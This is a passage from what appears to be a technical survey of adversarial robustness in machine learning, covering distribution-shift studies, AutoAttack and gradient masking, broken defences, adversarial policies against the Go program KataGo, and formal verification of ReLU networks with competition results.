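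Training can also make a network robust to one exact corruption and little else. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet network trained on Gaussian noise. It correctly classified 57% of images with severe Gaussian noise, but only 10% of the benchmark's published copies of the same images, which had also been JPEG-compressed. A person can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

AutoAugment did better than adversarial training on most of these corruptions without reducing clean accuracy. But robustness to corruptions does not make a model robust to attack. When researchers attacked PLAT and CARD-Deck, two of the leading methods for common corruptions, their robust accuracies on ordinary CIFAR-10 images were 0.1% and 1.0%.

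### Photographs from new sources

In the table above, the adversarially trained network scores 87.1% on images with altered brightness, against 94.9% for the comparison network. The change in brightness barely affects it, since it scores only 87.3% on clean images. The gap reflects its lower overall accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a way to separate the effect of a shift from a model's overall accuracy and applied it to 204 ImageNet models.

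They first plotted accuracy on a shifted test set (acc₂) against accuracy on the standard one (acc₁) for 78 models that nobody had tried to make robust. The points lay close to a straight line once both axes used the logit scale, logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), which stretches out the differences near 0% and 100%. The line gives a baseline β(x), the shifted accuracy to expect from an ordinary model with standard accuracy x. The effective robustness of a model f is the amount by which it beats that baseline:

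ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

A model can have positive effective robustness and still be less accurate under shift than the model it replaces. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, τ = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f), where f′ is the model with the intervention and f is the same model without it. In an invented example, an ordinary model scores 76% on standard images and 64% on shifted ones. After adversarial training it scores 62% and 53%, and the baseline for a model with 62% standard accuracy is 48% on the shifted images. The adversarially trained model's effective robustness is +5 points and its relative robustness is −11. It loses less accuracy from the shift than other models with the same standard accuracy, but it makes more mistakes than the ordinary model on both standard and shifted images.

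The linear relation with standard accuracy explained practically all the variation between ordinary models on ImageNetV2, a new test set collected by the original recipe, and 95% of it on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. Few of the 86 models with a robustness intervention scored noticeably above the line. Across these models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of −0.05 with robustness to PGD attacks and 0.24 with robustness to simulated corruptions. An assessor can therefore learn more about how an image classifier will do on new photographs from its ordinary test score than from its score under attack.

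Two datasets of video frames were an exception. Taori and colleagues compared a model's accuracy on one frame with its accuracy on the worst frame among its close neighbours, which look nearly identical to a person. Adversarially robust models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one dataset and 4.9 on the other. This makes sense because picking the worst of several near-copies is a natural version of the attack they were trained against. However, the ResNet-50 models had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points on the first dataset and −0.7 on the second. Engineers who replaced an ordinary model with an adversarially trained one would therefore get more consistent answers from frame to frame, but on average more errors on the worst frames.

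Results were mixed on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions of ImageNet objects. The best adversarially trained model in Taori and colleagues' tests had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and also gained 5.7 points of actual accuracy. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the dataset, tested a different adversarially trained model. The gap between its error rates on renditions and on ordinary photographs was 43.5 points, compared with 56.0 for a standard ResNet-50. But the gap was smaller only because errors rose more on photographs (from 7.9% to 25.1%) than on renditions (from 63.9% to 68.6%). A smaller gap between laboratory and field performance is therefore evidence of a safer model only if field performance has also improved.

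Hendrycks and colleagues disagreed with an earlier version of Taori and colleagues' paper, which had doubted that robustness to artificial changes carries over to real ones. They collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs, and every method that helped with simulated blur also helped with these. Varied data augmentation also helped on ImageNet-R, but not on photographs of shopfronts. Their models, trained on shopfronts in North America, had an error rate of about 27% on photographs from there and 57% on photographs from France, and none of four augmentation methods brought the French figure below 55%. Testing on photographs from a different camera or an earlier year hardly changed the error rate.

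Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that no method helps with every shift, and the reason they suggest is convincing. Larger models and varied augmentation make a network less dependent on texture and other local detail, which is what changes when a photograph is blurred or a dog is shown in embroidery. A French pharmacy differs from an American one in its architecture and signs, and distorting American pictures cannot add those features. Adversarial training has the same limitation, because its small pixel changes cannot turn one country's buildings into another's. The two groups differ mainly in emphasis, since Taori and colleagues accept that particular artificial tests may predict particular natural shifts.

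More training data helped most reliably in Taori and colleagues' study, but the gains were small and uneven. In the best case, training on 300 million extra images shrank the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points, while another model trained on the same collection gained nothing. Training on very large image collections also makes the tests harder to interpret. Hendrycks and colleagues report that pretraining on a billion Instagram images cut one model's error rate on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%. Instagram contains many drawings and cartoons, so the renditions in ImageNet-R may not have been a distribution shift for that model. The same uncertainty applies to any vision model pretrained on images from the open web, unless its developers can show what was in the data.

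### Whether robustness to attack survives a shift

This section has so far covered distribution shift without an attack. A deployed model may face both at once, but developers usually measure robust accuracy only on data similar to the training data.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, measured how much of it remains. They took 706 models trained to resist attack and ran about 60,000 evaluations. These covered 23 dataset shifts, of which 15 were simulated corruptions and 8 were new collections of images, and six kinds of attack that the models had not trained against. The average falls in robust accuracy, in percentage points, were:

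| Models trained on | Under dataset shift | Under unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l∞ attacks | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 attacks | 20 | 42 |
| ImageNet, l∞ attacks | 27 | 22 |

The model with the highest robust accuracy on familiar CIFAR-10 images fell from 70.7% to 44.4% under dataset shift and to 35.8% under the unforeseen attacks. Fog and contrast were again among the worst conditions, with average drops of 30 and 32 points. Some models also failed in ways that their standard scores did not predict. For example, one lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9.

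In the main comparison by Li and colleagues, the most and least robust models both lost a little over 40% of their initial robust accuracy under distribution shift, so progress on familiar data carried over in proportion. Li and colleagues stress that the most robust models lose the most. The best model lost about 30 points and the weakest 18, but the best also started with higher robust accuracy.

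For most dataset shifts, robust accuracy on shifted data rose almost linearly with robust accuracy on familiar data. Li and colleagues extrapolated this trend to a hypothetical model with 100% robust accuracy on familiar images. They predicted that its robust accuracy under dataset shift would be only 66% for CIFAR-10 with l∞ attacks, 71% for CIFAR-10 with l2 attacks, and 43% for ImageNet. They treat these figures as approximate ceilings for current methods.

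This is a long extrapolation, because the best CIFAR-10 model they list has a robust accuracy of about 71% on familiar data.

The ceiling also depends on the choice of scale. Li and colleagues fitted their line to plain percentages. On the logit scale Taori and colleagues used, any rising line reaches 100% on shifted data when it reaches 100% on familiar data, so there would be no ceiling. The slopes are more trustworthy over the range the models cover. For ImageNet in fog the slope is about 0.1, which means ten more points of robust accuracy on clear images correspond to about one more point in fog.

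Resistance to one kind of attack only weakly predicted resistance to others. Models that withstood larger l∞ changes also tended to withstand l2 changes. But for the CIFAR-10 models trained against l∞ attacks, robust accuracy barely correlated with resistance to StAdv, an attack that moves pixels instead of changing their values. Some training methods did better than the trend predicted, and one model ranked 70th on familiar attacks but 3rd when the ranking included distribution shifts and unforeseen attacks.

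Alhamoud and colleagues concluded that robustness generalizes to unseen domains, which sounds like the opposite result. They trained each model on images from several sources, then attacked it with l∞ changes of up to 2/255, both on images from those sources and on images from a source it had never seen. The last column below shows robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, the share of correct answers that withstood the attack.

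| Dataset | Clean accuracy, familiar → unseen | Robust accuracy, familiar → unseen | Share of correct answers that withstood the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (photos, art, cartoons, sketches) | 92.8% → 75.3% | 76.0% → 56.7% | 82% → 75% |
| OfficeHome | 72.0% → 52.2% | 52.3% → 34.0% | 73% → 65% |
| VLCS | 79.7% → 69.2% | 58.8% → 47.1% | 74% → 68% |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras) | 71.6% → 27.5% | 52.9% → 4.0% | 74% → 14% |
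| CAMELYON17 (tissue from a new hospital) | 95.3% → 91.4% | 83.3% → 61.0% | 87% → 67% |

Except on TerraIncognita, these falls are 12 to 22 points, much like those that Li and colleagues measured. Alhamoud and colleagues compare the result with an ordinary model, whose robust accuracy was close to zero everywhere, so 61% in a new hospital is a great improvement. But Li and colleagues compare it with the same model's score on familiar data, and by that standard a loss of 22 points is serious. Both papers also find that models with more robustness on familiar data tend to keep more of it elsewhere.

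Even an assessor who accepts both findings should not assume that robust accuracy measured at one site will hold at another. In the first three rows of the table, most of the loss in robust accuracy came from ordinary mistakes on unfamiliar images. In the new hospital, clean accuracy barely changed while resistance to attack fell sharply, so a routine accuracy check there would have missed the problem. On the wildlife cameras, almost no robust accuracy remained.

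### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, a trade-off that Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues described in 2018. Alhamoud and colleagues found the same trade-off on unseen data. On unseen PACS images, the ordinary model had a clean accuracy of 80.2% and a robust accuracy of 0.3%, while the model trained with TRADES, an adversarial training method, had 72.3% and 58.0%.

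The earlier example with two features shows how such a trade-off can arise even with unlimited data. The most accurate classifier there is almost never wrong, and it relies almost entirely on the small, steady feature, which averages +0.1 or −0.1. If an attacker can move each input by an l2 distance of up to 0.2, a typical +0.1 can become −0.1, and the classifier's error rate rises to 99.6%. A classifier that uses only the large feature is wrong 2.3% of the time without an attack and 5.5% of the time with one. Any classifier that is more accurate than the first one under attack is less accurate without an attack.

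This conclusion depends on the two classes overlapping once the attacker has moved the inputs. If every input of one class is more than 2ε away from every input of the other, a classifier that picks the nearer class makes no errors and withstands every change up to ε. The concentric spheres of the previous section are 0.3 apart, so a boundary halfway between them is perfectly accurate and withstands any change smaller than 0.15. Classes of photographs may also be far enough apart, since people still recognise the objects after changes of 8/255. If so, the trade-off in image models comes from limited data and imperfect training methods, and more data and better methods should reduce it.

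Results on CIFAR-10 give this view some support. Among the models that Li and colleagues list with one common architecture, clean accuracy rose from 87.5% for a 2020 method to 92.4% for a 2023 method, and robust accuracy rose from 56.7% to 67.3%. An ordinary network of that architecture scored 96.3% on clean images in Yin and colleagues' tests, so the 2023 method was still about four points less accurate on them.

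How much this loss of accuracy matters depends on the use. On the tissue images from the new hospital, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 93.6% to 91.4%. That is about two more errors per hundred images in routine use, while the attack it protects against may never happen. On the wildlife cameras, it lowered clean accuracy at new locations from 44.1% to 27.5% and gave almost no protection.

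## Testing by attack, and what a failed attack shows

The robust accuracies in the previous section all come from attacks, so each figure depends on how strong the attack was. An attack searches for an error inside the perturbation set. A successful attack produces an input that anyone can feed to the model to confirm the failure, but a failed attack may have missed an error. Researchers have repeatedly mistaken a failed attack for robustness, and others have then broken their defences with better attacks.

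### How projected gradient descent works

As a test, PGD runs the same search that adversarial training uses as its inner step. It starts at a correctly classified image x₀ or at a random point in the perturbation set. Each iteration moves every pixel value by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, then clips any value that is more than ε from the original or outside the valid brightness range. The search stops when the model gives a wrong class or it reaches its iteration limit.

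PGD follows the local slope of the loss, so it can stop at a low peak and miss an error at a higher one. In an invented example with one input value between −1 and 1, the loss has a low peak at −0.6, a valley at 0.1 and a high peak at 0.8, and the model makes an error only at the high peak. An attack that starts at 0 climbs to −0.6 and finds no error. A random start has a 45% chance of landing to the right of the valley, so five random starts all fail about 5% of the time. For a real image, the share of starting points that lead to an error is unknown and may be tiny.

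PGD's fixed step size is another weakness. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) found that the loss usually stops rising after a few iterations, so running many iterations does not make an attack strong. Auto-PGD, the paper's version, starts with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best result has stalled, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far.

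### Gradient masking

Gradient masking means that a model's gradients are useless to an attacker although errors are still close by. It can happen by accident. The usual loss for PGD is cross-entropy, which for class scores z is

L = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks towards zero as the model's probability for the correct class approaches 1. If the correct class has a score of 5 and the only other class has a score of 2, the wrong class has a probability of about 4.7%, and the gradient is large enough for the attack to use. Multiplying both scores by 100 doesn't change the model's decisions, but it reduces the wrong class's probability to about 10⁻¹³⁰. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero, so the computed gradient is also zero and projected gradient descent (PGD) can't change the input.

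Croce and Hein found this in a published CIFAR-10 model. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss left its accuracy at 79.7%, barely below its clean accuracy of 81.3%. Dividing the scores by a constant before running PGD was enough to give a much more accurate result. They also designed a loss that such scaling cannot affect, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

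Multiplying all the scores by 100 does not change the DLR loss, which is −0.75 for scores of 5, 2 and 1 and also for 500, 200 and 100. With this loss, Auto-PGD cut the model's accuracy to 41.2%. The choice of loss generally mattered more than the step size. Across 43 models, switching from cross-entropy to DLR lowered the average robust accuracy under Auto-PGD from 54.0% to 48.5%, while switching from the best version of ordinary PGD to Auto-PGD lowered it by only one or two points.

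### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack, with all settings fixed in advance so that the attacks need no tuning for each model. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other using the DLR loss to push the image towards each of nine wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes to the image and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

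Their results for five CIFAR-10 defences, with pixel changes of about 8/255, show why one attack is not enough. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Defence | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Neural level sets | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
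| Adversarial interpolation | 90.3 | 71.4 | 37.5 | 39.0 | 66.9 | 36.5 | 68.7 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |
| Modified softmax loss, no adversarial training | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |

FAB caused no errors in k-Winners-Take-All beyond those the model made without an attack, while random search turned most of its correct answers into wrong ones. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy makes the last model's defence look excellent, but Auto-PGD with the DLR loss shows that it is worthless.

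### Why an attack has to suit the defence

Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimum test, not the ultimate attack. An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence by someone who knows how it works. For example, if a defence rounds its inputs, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the attacker can run the real model forwards but replace the rounding step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. If a defence adds randomness, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs, as Croce and Hein did with 20 runs per step.

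RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It excludes models with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop that runs for each input, because no standard attack works reliably on them and these features usually make attacks harder to run without making the models much more robust (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020). The leaderboard also displays a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. Square Attack does not use gradients and should be weaker than attacks that do, so such a drop suggests that the model's gradients are masked.

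The warning applied to k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network. This makes the output change abruptly where it would normally change smoothly. Its developers reported 52.4% robust accuracy, but under AutoAttack it was 18.5%. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, and the figure fell to 7.4%, so even AutoAttack had overestimated robust accuracy by a factor of at least 2.5.

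### What a failed search proves

Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, use a simple counterexample to show that a failed attack does not prove robustness. The inputs are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the model is safe at x if f(x) ≤ 0. Let f be 1 on a small region B of total length ε and 0 everywhere else (ε here is the size of the error set, not a limit on pixel changes). The model is unsafe, but N independent, uniformly random samples all miss B with probability

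(1 − ε)^N

If B, the set of inputs on which the model fails, covers one millionth of all inputs, 100,000 random samples miss it with probability 0.999999^100,000, or about 90%. A million samples miss it 37% of the time, and reducing that chance to 5% takes about three million. For any fixed number of samples N, if B is small enough, the search will almost certainly miss it and the model will appear safe.

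Gokavarapu and colleagues state the result for attacks that choose each point using earlier answers, but their proof covers only independent samples. It also allows non-uniform sampling, for which the formula can fail because the sampling may happen to favour B. The conclusion holds despite both problems. If the interval is divided into 100 million equal pieces, any attack that uses only the model's outputs can cover at most 1% of them with a million points. Until it hits B, every answer is 0, so its choice of points can't depend on where B is. At least one piece therefore has no more than a 1% chance of being hit, and if B is that piece, the attack misses it at least 99% of the time.

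Attacks on real models do better than this because the loss usually slopes towards the errors. In 100 steps, a gradient attack routinely finds an error that random noise would almost never hit. In the counterexample, the output is completely flat up to the edge of B, as if its gradients were completely masked. The strength of the evidence from a failed gradient attack therefore depends on whether the model has slopes to follow, which the failure cannot establish. Gokavarapu and colleagues identify the missing assumption, which is that either the error set has a known minimum size or the search provably covers everything.

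A failed attack can still count as evidence. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that an image has an error nearby. If the attack finds 90% of the errors that exist, its failure lowers that probability to 9%. If it finds 10% of them, the probability falls only to 47%. Carlini and colleagues argue that a strong adversary's failure is good evidence of safety, and their argument applies to the first case. For a new kind of defence, nobody knows the detection rate, and the attack's record on older defences may be a poor guide to it.

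A proof can give a lower bound on a model's worst-case accuracy, whereas attacks give only an upper bound. The model that best withstood AutoAttack on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, kept 93.96% accuracy under pixel changes of up to 0.3. Its developers had trained it for formal verification, which proved that it classifies at least 93.32% of the test images correctly under any change within that limit. Its true worst-case accuracy on the test images is therefore between 93.32% and 93.96%.

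### The record of broken defences

An early case was defensive distillation, which trained a network on another network's softened outputs. Carlini and Wagner broke it with attacks that used a different loss function. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner then examined nine defences accepted at a leading 2018 conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and the other partly.

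Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, but often not well enough. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences whose developers had tried to test them this way.

Croce and Hein's study is the broadest of these re-evaluations. They ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components, and in 48 cases the robust accuracy was lower than the developers had reported. It was more than 10 points lower for 13 models and more than 30 points lower for 8. For the remaining model, the two figures differed by only 0.03 points, and its developers had used a test with 180 restarts that took far more computation than AutoAttack. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was also lower than reported in all nine tests of randomised defences, by more than 10 points in seven of them.

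Most of the remaining models lost less than seven points. The robust accuracy of standard adversarial training fell only from 47.0% to 44.0%, and the strongest models in the study were variations on it. So some defences largely held up. But a robust accuracy reported before independent re-evaluation deserves little trust, even if the developers followed the published guidance, because several of the overestimates came from papers that tried to follow it.

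*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews cases of the same problem after 2020, including diffusion purification, which uses an image generator to clean up each input before the model classifies it. Kassis and colleagues found in 2025 that earlier tests of this defense had calculated the gradients through the generator incorrectly and had sampled its randomness too few times. With both mistakes corrected, the apparent robustness collapsed. Talluri also reports that even TRADES can mask gradients under some training settings, and that a newer attack reduced accuracy further than AutoAttack did on 16 of 20 defended models.

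Adaptive attacks take expert time, and automating them is difficult. Talluri cites a 2025 benchmark in which the best AI agent broke 75% of defences written as simplified exercises but only 13% of those in real research code.

### Current figures on RobustBench

In April 2026, the leading model on RobustBench, which dates from 2024, had a clean accuracy of 93.68% on CIFAR-10 and a robust accuracy of 73.71% against pixel changes of up to 8/255. The record in late 2020 was 65.87%, so the best published robust accuracy has risen by about eight points in more than five years.

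On ImageNet the limit is 4/255, half as large. Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* page reproduces a version of the project's table last updated in March 2025, in which the top model had 59.68% robust accuracy and 78.62% clean accuracy. A better model may exist. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* claims to beat the previous ImageNet record by 11.4 points under AutoAttack, but its model is not in that table.

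Because these figures are upper bounds, the CIFAR-10 leader misclassifies, or can be made to misclassify, at least 26% of test images, about 6% without an attack and another 20% with one. For the ImageNet leader, the total is at least 40%.

MeanSparse, the second-placed CIFAR-10 model, is the leading model with an added operation that suppresses small variations in its internal features. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have been a record. When researchers attacked it again, using a smooth approximation of the added operation to calculate the gradients, its score fell to 73.10%, below that of the unmodified model. At least part of the apparent 1.6-point gain therefore came from AutoAttack being weaker against the modified model.

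### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether a system far better than any human at its task is harder to attack than image classifiers, which make many ordinary mistakes. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, they attacked KataGo, an open-source program for the board game Go that learned by playing against itself. Before each move, KataGo uses a neural network to guide a search through possible continuations.

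An adversary trained by playing repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo, with rewards for winning. It could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it did not use the network's gradients. Unlike an adversarial example, which slightly alters an input, this attack used legal moves that led to positions KataGo handled badly.

The first adversary won by exploiting a scoring rule. It left scattered stones in areas that KataGo effectively controlled, and KataGo passed, ending the game. Human players would normally treat those stones as lost, but the formal rules used for computer Go counted them, so KataGo lost on points. Critics objected that this was hardly Go. Wang and colleagues then stopped the attack by preventing KataGo from passing too early, and trained a new adversary against the corrected program.

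The new adversary found a real weakness in KataGo's play. It lured KataGo into building a ring of connected stones around a small group, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo's network kept rating its position as winning until the ring could not be saved, and losing so many stones decided the game. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It still won 72% when KataGo searched far more, examining ten million positions per move.

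The adversaries were not good at Go, and human amateurs could easily beat the first one. The ring strategy was simple enough for people to learn, and a strong amateur on the team used it without a computer's help to win over 90% of his games against a KataGo program on a public server. A Go program that beats strong players therefore won't always beat weaker ones. The ring adversary won a few per cent of its games against two other superhuman programs it had never trained against, so the weakness was not entirely specific to KataGo.

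Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first, which KataGo's developers had already adopted, was adding positions with such rings to the training data. The second was alternately training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds, and the third was building a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of network. Some of the defences worked against the old attacks, but new adversaries trained against each defended program won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games respectively. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring strategy, so the defenders had learned to counter particular versions of it rather than the strategy in general.

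The Go results show that a system with very high average skill can still perform badly in the worst case. In self-play, KataGo always faced an opponent that was trying to win, but that opponent played in KataGo's own style and seldom reached the positions the adversary exploited. KataGo's results against ordinary opponents would not have revealed the weakness either, because such positions are rare in normal games.

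The experiments do not show how common such weaknesses are in other fields. The researchers could play as many games as they liked against a program that never changed, and every game had a clear winner. Someone attacking a car or a medical scanner would usually have fewer attempts and less control over the inputs, and the system might have a fallback. Tseng and colleagues argue that robustness should be easy to achieve in Go, because the task is narrow and the programs are so strong, and that failure there is a bad sign for harder tasks. That is a reasonable argument for testing other systems in the same way.

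## Formal verification of neural networks

An attack may miss an error that exists, so formal verification tries to settle by proof whether there is one. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a property of the output, and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the set. For an image classifier, the set might be the perturbation set around one photograph, and the property might be that the correct class keeps the highest score. The verifier must analyze the whole set at once instead of testing one image at a time.

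A verifier can return a proof, return a counterexample (an input in the set that violates the property), or run out of time. It is sound if the property holds whenever it reports a proof, and complete if it always reaches a decision given enough time. Unsoundness is much worse than incompleteness because an unsound verifier may report a proof of a false property, whereas an incomplete one may fail to prove a true property and leave the assessor without an answer.

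### A small network worked by hand

Most of the networks that verifiers handle well use the ReLU function, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. The following network has two inputs and two ReLUs:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), margin = h₁ − h₂

The network gives the correct class as long as the margin is positive. At the point (1, 0.5), h₁ is 1.5, h₂ is 0.5 and the margin is 1. The verifier must determine whether the margin stays positive for all changes of up to ε in each input.

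Interval bound propagation, the simplest method, calculates the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity, layer by layer. With ε = 0.2, x₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.7. So x₁ + x₂ lies between 1.1 and 1.9, and x₁ − x₂ between 0.1 and 0.9. Both are positive, so the ReLUs change nothing, which proves that the margin is at least 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2.

With ε = 0.3, h₁ is at least 0.9 and h₂ is at most 1.1, so the lower bound on the margin is −0.2 and the proof fails, even though there is no counterexample. The lowest h₁ requires x₁ = 0.7 and the highest h₂ requires x₁ = 1.3, and no single input satisfies both. The interval method bounds h₁ and h₂ separately, without accounting for their dependence on the same inputs.

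A linear relaxation avoids much of this loss by keeping each quantity as a formula in x₁ and x₂. The input to the first ReLU is always positive, so h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂. The input to the second lies between −0.1 and 1.1, so this ReLU is undecided: it may be on or off. Over that range, its graph never rises above the straight line between its end points, which gives

h₂ ≤ (1.1/1.2) · (x₁ − x₂ + 0.1)

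margin ≥ 0.083x₁ + 1.917x₂ − 0.092

The right-hand side is lowest at x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.2, where it is 0.35. CROWN, a widely used method, does this for deep networks by substituting such lines layer by layer, from the output backwards, until the bound depends only on the inputs. Some ReLUs need a line below the graph instead of above it, and that line can have any slope from 0 to 1. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to make the bound as high as possible.

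Branch and bound removes the remaining error by splitting an undecided ReLU into its two cases. If the second ReLU is on, h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and the margin is 2x₂, which is at least 0.4. If it is off, h₂ = 0 and the margin is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.9. The true minimum is therefore 0.4, and the input (1, 0.2) attains it.

At ε = 0.3 the relaxation had already proved that the margin is positive, so the split only sharpened the number. At ε = 0.45 the proof depends on it:

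| Lower bound on the margin | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.6 | 0.35 | −0.1 |
| Branch and bound (exact) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

This network is safe for every ε below 0.5, but interval bounds can prove this only up to 0.25, and the linear relaxation up to about 0.42.

### Why exact verification is hard

A network with k undecided ReLUs has up to 2ᵏ cases, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. Branch and bound usually examines only a tiny fraction of them, because it can drop a whole group of cases as soon as the bound for that group is positive. Better bounds therefore mean fewer splits. But exact verification is NP-hard, so probably no method is fast on every network.

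The argument turns a 3-SAT problem into a network. The task in 3-SAT is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list, such as "a or b or not c", is true. Let each variable be a network input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). When the inputs are all 0 or 1, ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 if that clause is false and 0 if it is true, and the network's first output sums these terms over all the clauses. Its second output sums ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables, which is 0 only if every variable is exactly 0 or 1. Some input makes both outputs 0 if and only if the 3-SAT problem has a solution. A verifier that quickly decided every question about ReLU networks would therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT problem, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

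NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many actual networks are much easier to verify. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a test set of 100 networks built from such puzzles, with 2 to 100 variables. In the 2026 competition, four verifiers solved all 100.

### Collision avoidance for aircraft

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid another. Each network has 300 ReLUs, takes five inputs that describe the positions and movements of the two aircraft, and scores five advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues specified ten properties that such networks should have. One is that when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" must never have the lowest score.

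Checking four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each gives 186 problems. Verification originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Verifiers have improved a lot since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a verifier called PyRAT proved each of the first 45 problems in under three seconds. Verifiers also found counterexamples to some of the properties, so the networks do not always behave as specified.

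ACAS Xu suits verification because its networks are small and their inputs are physical quantities, so engineers can state a requirement for a whole range of distances and speeds. A proof then covers every encounter in that range, not just small changes to recorded encounters. This supports Goodloe's view that learned collision avoidance is open to conventional assurance in a way that perception is not.

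### Results of the verification competitions

In VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, the organisers run all the verifiers on cloud computers of equal cost. A verifier earns 10 points for each correct proof or valid counterexample, earns nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for each wrong result. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best verifier on each benchmark scores 100.

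In 2025, seven verifiers competed on 16 main benchmarks, for a maximum score of 1,600. α,β-CROWN won with 1,567, followed by NeuralSAT with 1,430 and PyRAT with 1,228. CORA, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox scored between 987 and 593. α,β-CROWN combines the linear bounds and branch and bound from the worked example, and runs them on a graphics processor (GPU).

The 2026 competition had 13 verifiers and 24 main benchmarks with 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN won again, scoring 2,344 of 2,400 points and solving 94% of the problems. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 2,279 points. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry that tries a PGD attack and then linear bounds without splitting, solved 46%.

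These are α,β-CROWN's results on some of the 2026 benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Problems | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 100% |
| Handwritten digits, slanted by a generator | 342,000–855,000 | 72 | 64 | 8 | 100% |
| Power-grid control | 4,000–680,000 | 69 | 62 | 6 | 99% |
| Indoor objects, camera movement | 466,000–7.4 million | 100 | 93 | 6 | 99% |
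| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 89% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 62% |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |

A problem counts as solved even when the verifier finds an adversarial example instead of proving the network robust. On the traffic signs, "80% solved" means that α,β-CROWN found adversarial examples in 36 of 45 cases, and no verifier proved any of the networks robust around any image. The most accurate of these networks recognises 96% of German signs in ordinary tests. However, the set contains only three images per network, with five sizes of pixel change for each, so it provides little evidence of how common the weakness is.

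### How far the methods scale

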